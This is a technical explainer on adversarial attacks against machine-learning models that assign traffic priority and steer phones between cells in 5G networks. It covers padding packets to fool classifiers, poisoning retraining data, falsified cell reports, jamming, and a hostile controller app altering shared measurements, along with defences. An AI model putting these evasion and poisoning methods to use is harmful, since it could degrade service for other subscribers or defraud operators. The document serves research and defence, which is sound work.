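# Adversarial traffic against AI-based 5G routing, and its defences: testing, fallback and real-time anomaly detection

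## How a 5G network decides which traffic goes first, and where machine learning takes part

The radio channels of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile network technology, carry phone calls, video, payments and the control signals of industrial machines, and at busy times they cannot carry everything at once. The operator therefore has to decide which data goes first, which radio site serves each device, and which route the data takes from there. Engineers have traditionally written fixed rules for these decisions, but operators are starting to hand parts of the work to machine learning models, which learn from past data how to predict or decide. This creates a weakness, because someone who controls some of the traffic or measurements that a model takes in can shape them so that the model gets the answer wrong.

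How much that matters depends on what the models control. People use "AI-based routing" to mean at least three decisions, each made by different equipment from different data.

### One packet, from the phone to the internet

When a phone sends a packet during a video call, the phone itself makes the first decision about it. It uses a short list of rules that it received when it connected from the session management function, the part of the operator's core network that sets up connections. Under *23.501 v20.2.0*, the architecture specification from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile standards worldwide, the phone compares each packet with a series of filters in a fixed order. The first filter that matches determines the packet's flow number, and the phone discards a packet that matches none. The filters check header fields such as addresses, port numbers and protocol, according to School of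 Specs' *What the network promises*, a plain-language guide to the same specification. Packets with the same number within one connection form a flow, which is the smallest unit of traffic that 5G treats separately.

The packet then crosses the air to the base station (gNodeB), the radio site that connects devices to the 5G network. The base station divides airtime among the flows and decides how to group them onto radio channels, a choice 3GPP deliberately leaves open. It sends the packet through a tunnel to the user plane function (UPF), the part of the core that forwards subscribers' data according to the rules it receives. Under 3GPP's specifications, the base station puts the flow number in the tunnel's header and adds a second marking, derived from the flow's priority, that ordinary routers along the way can read. At the UPF, the packet leaves the 5G system for the internet.

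The UPF sorts the reply traffic. It checks each packet against its own ordered list of filters and drops any that match none. The session management function supplies these filters over PFCP, the protocol the core network uses to control how the UPF forwards data. Tampering with these rules is a separate problem, because an attacker who can do so doesn't need to fool a model. According to 3GPP, the session management function also uses the flow's priority to determine the marking that routers will see on the downlink.

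Each flow has a priority class, the label that decides how the network treats it when capacity is short. Most classes come from a standard table, from which School of Specs picks these examples:

| Traffic | Priority level (lower goes first) | Time allowed between device and UPF | Packets that may go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that set up a call | 10 | 100 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Voice during the call | 20 | 100 ms | 1 in 100 |
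| Control of high-voltage electricity distribution | 21 | 5 ms | 1 in 100,000 |

Call set-up messages take priority over the call's audio because losing one may prevent the call, whereas a listener can tolerate losing a fragment of speech. A separate number from 1 to 15 determines which flows the network admits or drops when resources run out. Levels 1 to 8 are meant for services that the network has authorised, including emergency traffic. 3GPP ties this special priority to the subscription or to a request from the service, so under the fixed rules it does not depend on what a flow's traffic looks like.

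An operator can also divide the network into slices, each reserved for one kind of service and with its own guarantees. The operator may cap the total data rate that each device can use within a slice.

Everything described so far follows a list of rules that a person could read, except how the base station shares out airtime, which each manufacturer designs for itself.

### Three decisions under one name

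The policy control function in the core decides which priority class or slice a flow gets. Until recently, it did this partly by trial and error. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) describes how the function applied settings to a flow, requested statistics on how well the service was running, then changed the settings and tried again, often several times. Under Release 19 of the standard, which 3GPP was finishing in late 2025, the function can instead specify the required quality, and a model returns possible settings with the quality it predicts for each. The model's inputs come from the applications, other parts of the core and the operator's management system.

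A model can also shift resources between slices based on measurements of how each one is performing, as in specification TS 104 226 from the European standards body ETSI. A more direct approach is to have a model examine the traffic itself and work out what kind of application produced it. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine learning in radio networks, lists such classification among the established uses of machine learning in computer networks generally. The difference matters considerably for security because a phone's owner has little control over a slice's overall performance figures but a great deal of control over the size and timing of the packets the phone sends.

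Traffic steering, the decision about which cell should serve each device, uses other data. (A cell is the area that one set of antennas covers; a base station may run several.) The simplest method uses no model and connects the phone to the cell with the strongest signal. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two learned methods. One learns a policy by trial and reward. The other forecasts how good the user's experience would be after a move to each neighbouring cell. 3GPP also foresees models that use load predictions to balance load between cells, and models that choose a phone's next cell by predicting how well the phone would perform there. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, the overall description of the 5G radio network, lists the inputs as measurements from phones and measurements, feedback and predictions from neighbouring base stations. A steering model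 therefore depends on reports from other equipment for much of its input. This may be tolerable while a single operator runs every base station, but Aizikovich and colleagues point out that operators increasingly share sites and equipment with other companies.

The last of the three decisions is which path data takes across the operator's wider network, through the links and routers between radio sites, core and internet. It is the only one that a network engineer would ordinarily call routing. The 5G system gives those routers the priority marking described above, but the transport network determines which link each packet takes. Kirana and colleagues write that where a central controller programs the routers, a model can use traffic patterns, user behaviour and the state of the network to choose better routes.

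### The controllers and the analytics function

Many of the attacks and defences in the research literature concern Open RAN, an approach to building the radio network from different companies' parts, connected through open interfaces. Its distinctive component is the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform for apps that adjust the radio network, often using machine learning. The near-real-time controller runs xApps, which make decisions in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and a single controller can affect service for hundreds or thousands of devices. The non-real-time controller runs rApps on cycles longer than a second. It also trains models and sends policies to the near-real-time controller, such as the threshold at which a phone should change cells.

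Neither controller handles individual packets. The electricity-control class in the table allows 5 milliseconds in all, of which 3 are left for the radio, so a packet in that class must arrive before an xApp can finish even its shortest cycle. The base station therefore does this scheduling itself. The apps change the conditions under which it schedules, such as which phones it has to serve. In the steering design that Aizikovich and colleagues tested, for example, one xApp picks out badly served phones, another forecasts how well nearby cells would serve them, and a third orders the move. An app on a 10-millisecond cycle can act a hundred times a second, too often for a person to approve each action. A person could conceivably approve each change from an rApp that proposes one every quarter of an hour.

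In the core, the corresponding component is the network data analytics function, or NWDAF. It collects data from sources that 3GPP lists, including other core functions, applications, the management system and location services, and produces statistics about the past or predictions. One part trains models and the other applies them. According to 3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description*, the functions that receive the analytics "decide how to use" them. A newer task for NWDAF is predicting signalling storms, which are sudden floods of control messages that can overwhelm the core. Taksande and colleagues explain that NWDAF can identify the likely source and how long the prediction is valid, but the response depends on the operator's policy.

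The standard gives NWDAF an advisory role. However, an operator can configure its policy function to apply whichever settings have the best predicted quality, without further review. An attacker who can manipulate the prediction can then change the decision. The standard also permits a much more cautious configuration.

### Four terms for attack and defence

An adversarial input is traffic or a measurement that someone has deliberately shaped to make a model give a wrong output. *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (Usama, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual mathematical version. Let f be the model, x the original input and t the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, then submits x + δ in place of x. For example, if a model sorts traffic by packet size and timing, an attacker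 might add just enough padding and delay to a file download for the model to classify it as a video call. Researchers look for the smallest change partly because a large one is easier to notice. In a network, the altered download must also still work.

Evasion means misleading a trained model while it is in use. For example, a live network might treat the subscriber's padded download as a video call, and this would last as long as the subscriber kept padding. Poisoning means misleading a model by corrupting the data the operator uses to train or retrain it. For example, a few hundred devices might report terrible service, week after week, in a cell that is half empty. If the operator retrained its steering model on those records, the new model would keep avoiding the cell after the false reports stopped. 3GPP has made some provision against poisoning. NWDAF is supposed to detect devices that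 behave abnormally, and it may delete their data and produce a new model without it.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Usama and colleagues distinguish full knowledge ("white-box"), partial knowledge ("grey-box") and no knowledge ("black-box"). An attack that needs full knowledge is a much smaller worry for an operator that keeps its model private, though an attacker can sometimes build a substitute model and practise on that.

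An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new data departs from it. The xApp in *Rogue Cell* that picks out badly served phones detects anomalies with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random points. An unusual record ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so a phone whose service suddenly collapses while its neighbours' stays steady would stand out. This detector is meant to find phones that need a new cell. Using the same technique to catch attackers is harder, because an attacker may be trying to look normal.

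### What models decide in live networks

By March 2026, 88 operators had launched standalone 5G, the version with a full 5G core, according to Omdia figures reported in Advanced Television's *5G core spending rose 83% in Q4 2025* (2026). Many countries therefore have standalone networks, but there is much less evidence that machine learning models make routing decisions on them, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest.

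The evidence is strongest for traffic steering. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Verizon, a large American operator, announced that week that it would roll out Ericsson's controller nationwide. In the press release, which Investing News Network carries as *Verizon and Ericsson partner to transform AI-native Autonomous Networks*, a Verizon vice president says the company has demonstrated AI traffic steering "in a live environment" with significant gains. This is an operator's direct statement that a model has steered real phones, but it describes only a demonstration and gives no figure. The percentages in the release, such as up to 8.9% more downlink throughput, are for a different app, which adjusts the shape of antenna beams. The companies describe that app, but not the steering one, as running around the clock with no human in the loop.

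The German operator Deutsche Telekom reports in *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) that a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 is live. One agent searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events and estimates the crowds. Another checks whether nearby antennas can cope and recommends measures, and a third carries them out by reallocating resources or changing configurations. Work that used to take about an hour now takes minutes. The company does not specify whether those changes include moving phones between cells. The agents verify what they find, but part of their input comes from web pages that anyone can write.

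Other announcements show less than their headlines suggest. Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* (2025) announces the first app from an outside developer to change a live network, but does not disclose what the app optimised or whether it used machine learning. Verizon runs a Samsung model on a controller in its commercial network, but that model saves energy, by 15% on average according to Converge Digest's *Verizon Deploys AI-Driven Open RAN with Samsung and Qualcomm*. AT&T and its partners had an AI system write an rApp in 2025, but the developer, Aira Technologies (2026), says the trial took place in a test environment. The Omdia analyst James Crawshaw, quoted in TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, thinks only a few suppliers have shown rApps working at production level over the open interfaces.

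Models are also moving into the base station, where they act faster than any controller. TelecomTV's *Ericsson embeds AI in its RAN* reports that fifteen operators had tried or deployed Ericsson's package by mid-2026, a count that combines trials with regular use. The package includes a scheduler for link adaptation, which matches the transmission to the quality of the radio signal. This affects how fast a phone's data moves but not its priority class. Nokia (2026) is also applying AI to scheduling. Its live example, from the Finnish operator Elisa, showed voice, data and video analytics running on one shared platform, but this is not evidence that a model chose whose data went first. BT plans a live trial for 2027.

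The fixed rules still apply to priority classes. 3GPP's *Network functions and entities* specifies that the policy function takes input from NWDAF only "if present", and School of Specs notes that the core uses subscription values and local settings where an operator has no dynamic policy. It is less clear whether machine learning helps select slices. BT is adding a function that selects a slice by time, location, subscription, load and the needs of the application, and Ericsson told Pearce (2026), in *MWC26*, that it can adjust the assignments in real time. Pearce's report does not mention AI, and a table of rules could do everything it describes.

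The public evidence has large gaps. Verizon's and AT&T's announcements concern rApps, the slower kind, so they don't show that an xApp steers phones in a commercial network, although much of the attack research targets xApps. Neither these announcements nor Deutsche Telekom's and BT's describe NWDAF predictions setting the priority of live traffic, or a model choosing paths across the transport network. Operators may be doing any of this without announcing it. The standards don't show whether they are, because 3GPP puts the algorithms and models for the radio network outside its scope, and base stations do not exchange information about how well their models perform. An operator can therefore comply with every specification without publishing which model steers its customers' phones or how often that model is wrong.

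## How a phone's own traffic can mislead a model that assigns priority

Subscribers produce the traffic that a priority model classifies, so anyone with a data plan has some influence over its input. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, argue that this influence is enough to do harm. Earlier research on attacks against 5G models generally assumed an attacker who could inspect the model, query it or tamper with its training data. Operators keep the model and its data inside their own networks, so such an attacker would usually have to break in first. An ordinary subscriber can influence the model without breaking in, because the network already carries the phone's traffic.

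### An attacker who sees no further than the phone

Apruzzese and colleagues call this attacker "myopic". The attacker knows some of the model's features, which are the numbers and categories that software computes from raw traffic, such as how many packets a flow contains. An attacker can learn this much from research papers and technical reports.

In the paper's study of network slicing, the attacker knows that the model uses addresses, ports, duration, packet counts and byte counts, but can manipulate only the packet and byte counts. The network assigns the phone's address, the service at the other end determines one of the ports, and the operator's recording equipment affects the duration. Sending more packets or bytes also changes other features, in ways the attacker can't work out in advance.

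The attacker never sees the model's output, which goes to a network function that combines it with other information, such as what other phones are doing, before allocating resources. If a download speeds up, the attacker doesn't know whether the model has put it in a different class or a nearby user has stopped streaming. Many published attacks work by trying a change, checking the model's output and adjusting. Apruzzese and colleagues think the myopic attacker can only guess. That may underestimate a patient attacker, who could time several hundred padded and unpadded downloads at busy hours and compare the averages.

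An attack can be worthwhile even if the attacker has to guess. A real attacker doesn't need the smallest change that works, only one whose benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The attacker can also connect more phones, each with a valid subscription. Operators' contracts increasingly promise individual customers a level of service, with penalties for missing it, so bad service on even the attacker's own phones could cost the operator money. Several telecoms companies told Apruzzese and colleagues in interviews that the attacks were feasible. In *On Attacking Future 5G Networks with Adversarial Examples*, a survey that concentrates on radio signals, Zolotukhin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) agree that an outsider normally can't see the model's inputs or outputs.

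### Changing the features and changing the traffic

A subscriber can change packets but can't edit the numbers that the operator computes from them. Let x be the original traffic, F_x the list of features that software computes from it, M the model and e a change. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of successful attack:

- Feature-space change: M(F_x + e) ≠ M(F_x)
- Traffic-space change: M(F_(x+e)) ≠ M(F_x)

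In the first definition, e changes the list of features directly. In the second, e changes the packets, and the software computes a new list from them. Both definitions assume that the change doesn't affect the right answer. For example, padding a download doesn't make it a different kind of traffic.

Changing features directly is easier, but the resulting values may not match any possible traffic. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, give the example of a model that uses both the shortest and the longest gap between packets. A search that adjusts each feature separately may make the shortest gap longer than the longest, which is impossible. It may also choose a duration and packet rate that imply fewer packets than the original flow had, even though the attacker can only add packets.

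Their program, PANTS, deals with this by combining the usual search with a constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions or reports that none exist. The search proposes features that would mislead the model, and the solver looks for real packets with those features, within limits on what the attacker can do. PANTS adds the features one at a time, starting with those the search changed most, and drops any that the solver can't fit in. Finally, it runs the packets through the model to check that the answer is wrong.

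In *Gremlins in the Network*, a paper from the cable industry's research organisation CableLabs, Haefner and Schwenke (2024) tried to get attacks past intrusion detectors by altering flow records, the summaries that network equipment makes of each conversation. They tried to keep the records valid, and in one set of runs held the source and destination addresses fixed. But a valid record is weaker evidence than a packet sequence, because an attacker would still have to produce traffic that results in that record.

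Apruzzese and colleagues had no live 5G network to attack, so they altered packets in existing traffic recordings and recomputed the features from the altered packets. They treat this as equivalent to changing live traffic if the attacker could make the same change, the change respects the protocol's limits, and every value that depends on it is updated.

### The slicing study

For slicing, the researchers used CTU-13, a set of traffic recordings from a university campus that their paper dates to 2013. The model had to separate active flows, such as a person browsing the web, from background flows, such as an automatic check for updates. The idea is that devices with active flows belong in more important slices. For each of eight recordings, the researchers used 13 features to train a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees.

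The forests had an accuracy of 0.99, but more than 95% of the flows were background, so a model that labelled every flow as background would score above 0.95. The F1 score for active flows, which combines the share of active flows the model finds with the share of its "active" labels that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1.

The attacker owned six devices, about 5% of the hosts by the paper's count, although its appendix mentions almost 300 hosts, which would make it 2%. The researchers appended up to 300 random bytes to the packets these devices sent, corrected the checksums, discarded any packets that had become inconsistent and computed new flow records. As an evasion attack, this had little effect for three of the devices and a strong effect for the other three, and a myopic attacker would not know which were which. Buying more phones should produce more successes, but it would not make any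 single phone reliable.

Poisoning had a wider effect. Operators have to retrain such a model from time to time because traffic changes, and the attacker's flows can end up in the new training data. The researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the attacker's training flows with padded versions, retrained the forest and tested it on unaltered traffic from the whole network. When they replaced at least half, performance fell for everyone, although the padded flows made up only 1% to 5% of the training data. The labels were still correct, since a padded active flow counted as active, but the padding made the examples misleading.

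The risk depends on how operators choose their training data. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) presents another attack that leaves the labels unchanged and works with a small share of poisoned data, but it also describes poisoning as often "remarkably difficult" for data as constrained as network flows. Zolotukhin and colleagues are more sceptical and think poisoning can succeed only if the operator's data pipeline has a major flaw, such as training on data from an untrusted source. But the operator in the slicing study does something close to that by retraining on its customers' traffic. It has checked that they have a subscription, but that doesn't show that their traffic is honest. 3GPP's provision for deleting data from abnormal devices would help if the padding looked abnormal enough.

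The study is limited as evidence about 5G because its recordings are old and come from a wired campus network, with no phones moving between cells and no shared radio channel. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that operators still use flow records and that other researchers have proposed them for 5G slicing. That justifies the choice of features, but the mix of active and background traffic on a phone in 2026 surely differs from that on a campus computer in 2013. No network function acted on the forest's labels either, so the study measured only wrong labels, and any effect on service is an inference.

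### A worked example

An invented model shows why some padding works and some doesn't. Suppose an operator gives a flow priority if its score s is above 0, where

s = 3 − 0.005 × mean packet size in bytes.

This is crude, but the idea is sensible because voice packets tend to be small and download packets large. A download with 1,400-byte packets scores 3 − 7 = −4 and gets no priority.

Now suppose the model counts packets in both directions, and the phone sends two 60-byte junk packets for every data packet it receives. The mean size falls to (1,400 + 60 + 60) / 3, or about 507 bytes. The score rises to 0.47, and the same download gains priority. The junk packets add 120 bytes for every 1,400 bytes downloaded, or about 9%.

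The operator can respond by adding a second feature:

s = 3 − 0.005 × mean packet size − 0.01 × packets per second.

At 100 data packets a second, the padded download produces 300 packets a second in total. The new term subtracts 3, the score falls to about −2.5, and the trick fails. It works only below about 16 data packets a second, or roughly 0.17 megabits per second. Sending four junk packets for each data packet raises the limit to about 27 data packets a second, or 0.3 megabits per second, but few people would go to this trouble for such a slow download.

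| Flow | Mean size (bytes) | Packets per second | Score, first rule | Score, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain download | 1,400 | 100 | −4 | −5 |
| Padded download | 507 | 300 | 0.47 | −2.5 |
| Padded download, slowed down | 507 | 45 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Voice call | 200 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast sensor feed | 200 | 250 | 2 | −0.5 |

The second feature helps because the junk packets that lower the mean size also raise the packet rate, which works against the attacker. A second feature that the junk packets don't change, such as the time of day, would not have stopped this trick. So a model with 13 features isn't necessarily harder to mislead than a model with two. The difficulty depends on whether the change that improves one feature for the attacker makes another one worse, and by how much.

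The last row of the table shows a legitimate sensor feed that sends many small packets. It had priority under the first rule and loses it under the second, without any attack. The operator could reduce the weight on packet rate, but then faster padded downloads would also get priority. A real model is harder to analyse than this one. The trade-off is visible in a single weighted sum, whereas a random forest may contain combinations of thresholds at which the second feature makes no difference.

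Another option is to use features that a phone can't change. Apruzzese and colleagues tested a slicing model of this kind, DeepSlice, which chooses among three slices from inputs such as the delay that a service can tolerate. A myopic attacker could influence only the hour and day of the connection, and none of the attempts succeeded. DeepSlice also had perfect accuracy on synthetic data, which suggests that the protected inputs almost determine the right slice. If so, choosing the slice may not need machine learning. A model that has to infer the application from encrypted packets doesn't have such inputs.

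### Who gains priority and who loses it

Jin and Apostolaki describe an operator whose classifier picks out real-time traffic, such as online games, and sends it over a fast, low-capacity path. An app developer could alter the size or timing of some packets so that the classifier mistakes the app for a game. The app would then run faster than its competitors. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that "rational" may describe such a developer better than "malicious".

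In tests of PANTS, an attack method with complete access to the model, the attacker controlled one end of the connection. It could delay the flow by up to 20% of its duration, inject up to 20 packets and pad up to 20% of the packets, in one direction only. In an example chosen to show how vulnerable classifiers can be, PANTS succeeded 81% of the time against a simple neural network, 94% against a convolutional one and 99.8% against a transformer. Its median success rate was 35% across three classification tasks, four types of model and two kinds of attacker, one of which could only delay packets from inside the network. Amoeba, an older method that learns from the model's outputs without access to its internals, had a median of 20%. A myopic attacker doesn't see those outputs, so the high figures are best read as a worst case.

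Urgent traffic can be delayed or lost even if the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a cell can carry 20 megabits per second of priority traffic and its calls need 15. Under the first rule of the worked example, five padded downloads, each at 100 data packets a second, add about 6 megabits per second, which brings the total to about 21. Every call still has the right label, but some of its packets arrive late or not at all. The attacker may have wanted only a faster download, but someone who wanted to disrupt calls could use the same padding on more phones.

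The model may also put urgent traffic in the wrong class. In an evasion attack by a phone's owner, the misclassified traffic is the owner's own. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of an active flow that ends up in a background slice. Degrading one's own service makes sense as an attack on the operator mainly if the operator has to pay penalties, or if the wrong label also disrupts how the network shares resources among other users. Poisoning threatens others more directly, because a badly retrained model also makes mistakes about phones that the attacker has never touched.

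Both harms can occur only if an operator assigns priority by what traffic looks like. The fixed rules for special priority don't work that way, and no operator has publicly described a live 5G network in which a traffic classifier assigns priority. For now, these attacks are a reason to be careful when building such a network.

### What later attacks on packets add

Altering packets as they leave was possible before 2022. In *Adversarial Network Traffic*, Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020) computed general-purpose disturbances that they could inject into live traffic without holding it back first. These greatly reduced the performance of deep-learning classifiers. Newer attacks tailor the change to the flow and aim for a particular wrong classification.

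*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) trains a model to disguise one application's traffic as another's. It addresses censorship, where a user wants blocked traffic to pass for a specific permitted application, but disguising a download as a call presents a similar problem. The target classifier uses the size, direction and timing of a connection's first 30 packets. The attacker practises on its own classifiers, trained on separately collected traffic, and never queries the real one. NetGuise can pad and delay packets, by default adding up to 30% to the bytes and 50% to the time, but it can't shrink, split, add or reorder them.

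With all 30 packets available in advance, NetGuise made the model assign about 82% of flows to the chosen class, on both VPN and mobile traffic. Someone sending live traffic can't know the later packets in advance. When NetGuise had to alter each packet before the next was available, its success rate fell to 33% on VPN traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic, where the first packets vary much more between connections. The 5.6% figure is the most relevant to a phone network.

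However, it counts only flows that landed in the class the attacker wanted. If any wrong class counts as a success, the live success rate was 56% on VPN traffic and 42% on mobile traffic. A flow loses priority if the model puts it in any lower-priority class, but gaining priority requires a specific wrong class. On this evidence, a disguise prepared without access to the operator's model is much more likely to confuse a mobile classifier than to get a download treated as a call.

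Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about priority. First, NetGuise needs a cooperating relay on the far side of the classifier to shape the returning traffic, so a phone alone is not enough, although a subscriber could run the relay on a rented server. Second, NetGuise can make packets larger but not smaller. In all four disguises that Wu and colleagues analyse in detail, the target application had larger packets on average than the original, whereas a bulk download posing as a voice call has to lower its average packet size. The invented phone above did this by adding small packets, which PANTS allows within limits and NetGuise does not.

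The disguise can be only a small burden for the person using it. On live VPN traffic, NetGuise added only 3% more bytes. The first 30 packets took about 50% longer, but a slow start hardly affects a long download. The padding may affect other users. In a separate test on a link already running at capacity, the full disguise raised the load to 124% and the link dropped 1.8% of packets, more than the 1% loss that the standard priority class for voice allows. At three-quarters of capacity, the link dropped nothing.

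*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026), a re-evaluation of encrypted-traffic classifiers, helps separate the effects of deliberate disguise from those of ordinary network trouble. An extra 25 milliseconds of variation in packet timing lowered the classifier's average F1 score across classes by only 0.025, and losing 5% of packets lowered it by 0.011. The only deliberate disguises that worked were those that destroyed the information in packet sizes, and they required many extra bytes. NetGuise, which fails most of the time, probably needs so few extra bytes because it puts them where they matter for one particular disguise.

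Wu and colleagues tested a classifier that ignores features the sender can change. When it used only packet directions, which NetGuise can't alter, the success rate of the full-knowledge attack on VPN traffic fell from 82% to under 3%. But the classifier's F1 score on undisguised traffic also fell, from 97% to 42%, which would make it useless for assigning priority. Waiting for more packets worked better. When the classifier used the first 100 packets and the attack still changed only the first 30, the attack's success rate fell to 26% and the F1 score stayed at about 98%. However, urgent traffic then has to wait longer to be classified, and an attacker can respond by disguising more packets.

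Larger models still have this problem. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) tested four transformer models for network traffic by altering bytes in their inputs, and all four were more sensitive to changes in the bytes that mattered most to the classification than to random changes. Certified defences guarantee that no change within stated limits can alter a model's answer. Apruzzese and colleagues left them out in 2022 because they considered them tailored to images, but Yan, Liu and colleagues have since developed one for traffic classifiers in *CertTA* (2025).

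## How false reports from cells and apps mislead traffic steering

A traffic-steering model works from measurements such as signal strength, data rates and load, and doesn't inspect packets. Most of these measurements reach the controller through base stations. An attacker who wants to steer phones to the wrong cell therefore has to falsify measurements, either where equipment takes them or on their way to the model.

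### The steering loop

Aizikovich and colleagues attacked the steering apps of the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project that publishes working controller software. A monitoring xApp writes measurements from cells and phones to the controller's database. The three xApps described earlier then act on these measurements. The isolation forest flags badly served phones, the predictor forecasts their service in neighbouring cells, and the steering app orders the handover to a new cell. The loop repeats as new measurements arrive. The forecast is the weak point because it depends partly on what each cell reports about itself.

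Suppose a phone gets 2 megabits per second from its current cell and could get 12 from cell B or 6 from cell C. With accurate reports, the phone moves to B. If C's owner alters C's reports so that the predictor forecasts 15 for C, the phone moves to C and gets 6. The user sees an improvement, so has no reason to complain.

The loop also limits the attack, because the predictor evaluates only phones that the isolation forest has flagged. The loop won't steer a phone with good service to C, however good C looks.

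### A cell that exaggerates its service

Aizikovich and colleagues designed the APATE attack, in which the attacker is a company that runs a cell in a network shared by several operators. When an operator can't serve its own customers, another company's cell takes them on and their own operator pays for the service, so a cell that attracts more phones earns more. The attacker sends the false reports from its own cell, so it doesn't have to break into anything, but it must know which steering method the network uses.

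The attacker first trains a substitute model that imitates the controller's predictor. The attacker can test any number of altered reports on the substitute without the operator noticing, then send the controller only those that fooled it. This relies on the two models making similar mistakes. The steering apps in the experiment came from public software, and a private predictor trained on private data would probably be harder to imitate.

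Let R be the cell's honest report, Q the predictor, y the correct forecast and L a measure of the forecast's error. The attacker looks for the change

δ* = argmax L(Q(R + δ), y)

and reports R + δ*. Taken literally, this formula also rewards forecasts that are far too low, which would drive phones away. In the experiment, the researchers sorted forecasts into poor, average, good and excellent, and aimed for a higher category than the true one. They used HopSkipJump, an existing attack method that needs to see only which category a model returns.

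The testbed's simulator modelled six cells and 50 phones moving at random, while the open-source controller ran the steering apps on separate cloud infrastructure. After each step, the simulator sent its measurements to the controller, which returned handover orders for the simulator to carry out. The false reports therefore passed through working controller software, but the radio conditions and phones were simulated.

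The cell sending false reports served 10.61 phones on average, compared with 4.27 when its reports were accurate. The paper's headline figure of 248.5% is the first number as a percentage of the second, so the increase was about 148%. The cell's share of the 50 phones rose from under 9% to 21%.

Subscribers could lose because some would have had better service from another cell, and because everyone in the cell sending false reports has to share it with more phones. If that cell divides its airtime equally, each phone's share falls by about 60%, but phones that stay in the neighbouring cells have less competition. Aizikovich and colleagues argue that the attack harms service, but their headline result is a count of phones and doesn't show how much anyone's service deteriorated. They also built a detector for false reports, called MARRS.

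*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an attack on the steering apps in Open RAN's reference software. Aizikovich and colleagues later added an attacker who is a legitimate part of the network and has a financial motive.

### Steering models that learn by trial and reward

Other steering models learn by reinforcement instead of forecasting service and then applying a rule. They try out decisions in a simulator and receive a numerical reward for good ones. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues attacked an xApp of this kind in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024). The xApp represents the network as a graph of cells and phones, scores the possible connections and picks the highest-scoring one. During training, its reward depended on total throughput and on the data rate of the worst-served phone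 in each cell.

The researchers measured the coverage rate, the data rate that 95% of phones exceed. Without an attack, the xApp achieved a coverage rate 54% higher than a rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

A wrong choice by such a model may do little harm, since a phone's second-best cell may be nearly as good as its best. The researchers therefore designed the attack to send as many phones as possible to the same large cell, which overloads it while other cells have spare capacity. They tested it in simulation on five layouts of six cells and 50 phones.

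The abstract gives a loss of up to 50%, but the damage depended heavily on where the attacker was. The largest measured loss was 48%, and it required a compromised xApp that could write directly to the model's inputs. Changes of about 6% of each input's maximum value were enough to cause this loss. The coverage rate fell to 0.16 gigabits per second, below the 0.2 that the strongest-signal rule achieved without an attack.

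An attacker outside the controller can instead use a radio transmitter to disturb the reference signals that phones measure. Disturbances of up to 9 decibels, or about eight times the receiver's noise power, lowered the coverage rate by about 13% if the attacker knew the model fully and by about 10% if it used a substitute model. The strongest jamming lowered the rate by up to 25%. These figures may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the simulation allowed a separately chosen change for every pair of phone and cell, which would be difficult with a real transmitter.

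An operator watching only the network's total capacity would miss the attack, because the total hardly changed while the worst-served phones lost much of their speed. Under the strongest-signal rule, by contrast, noise lowered total capacity but raised the coverage rate by spreading phones more evenly between cells. However, the rule was tested with random noise, and the model with noise chosen to do the most harm. An attacker could presumably mislead the rule too, by making one cell look strongest to every phone.

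Balakrishnan and colleagues then retrained the model in two ways. Adversarial training added attacked examples to the training data, while the second method penalised the model when a small disturbance changed its choice. Both improved the coverage rate under jamming by about 15% compared with no defence, but only the penalty still helped at 21 decibels.

### An attack from another app

The 48% loss assumes that an attacker can alter the model's inputs. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) explain how another app on the same controller could do this. Apps share a database of measurements. The operator checks an app's certificate and software integrity before installing it, but most controllers don't monitor its behaviour afterwards. If the operator has mistakenly given the app permission to write measurements as well as read them,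 it can change the measurements that other apps read.

Gajjar and colleagues attacked an xApp that detects radio interference and an rApp that saves power by switching off cells. They did not attack steering, which they name as future work.

The interference xApp uses spectrograms, which are images of a radio signal's frequencies over time, to detect jammers. The hostile app observes 3,000 spectrograms and the xApp's output for each, then trains a clone on them. The best clone matched the xApp's output 99.6% of the time.

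Speed is the main difficulty. An xApp's decision cycle lasts at most a second, but tailoring a change to one spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with a small clone and 4 seconds with the best one. At that pace, 64.5% and 87.5% of spectrograms respectively went through unaltered. The researchers therefore computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern u that misleads the classifier C on most inputs:

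C(x + u) ≠ C(x) for most x, with the size of u below a set limit ε.

To find the pattern u, the program goes through sample inputs. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the answer, the program adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then trims the result back to the limit. The program does this before the attack, so during the attack the hostile app only has to add a stored pattern to each new input, which takes almost no time.

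The pattern has to be fairly strong because it isn't tailored to any one input. With the best clone and a strength limit of 0.1, the xApp was still right 98.8% of the time. At a limit of 0.5, its accuracy fell to 37.3%, which is worse than guessing between the two answers.

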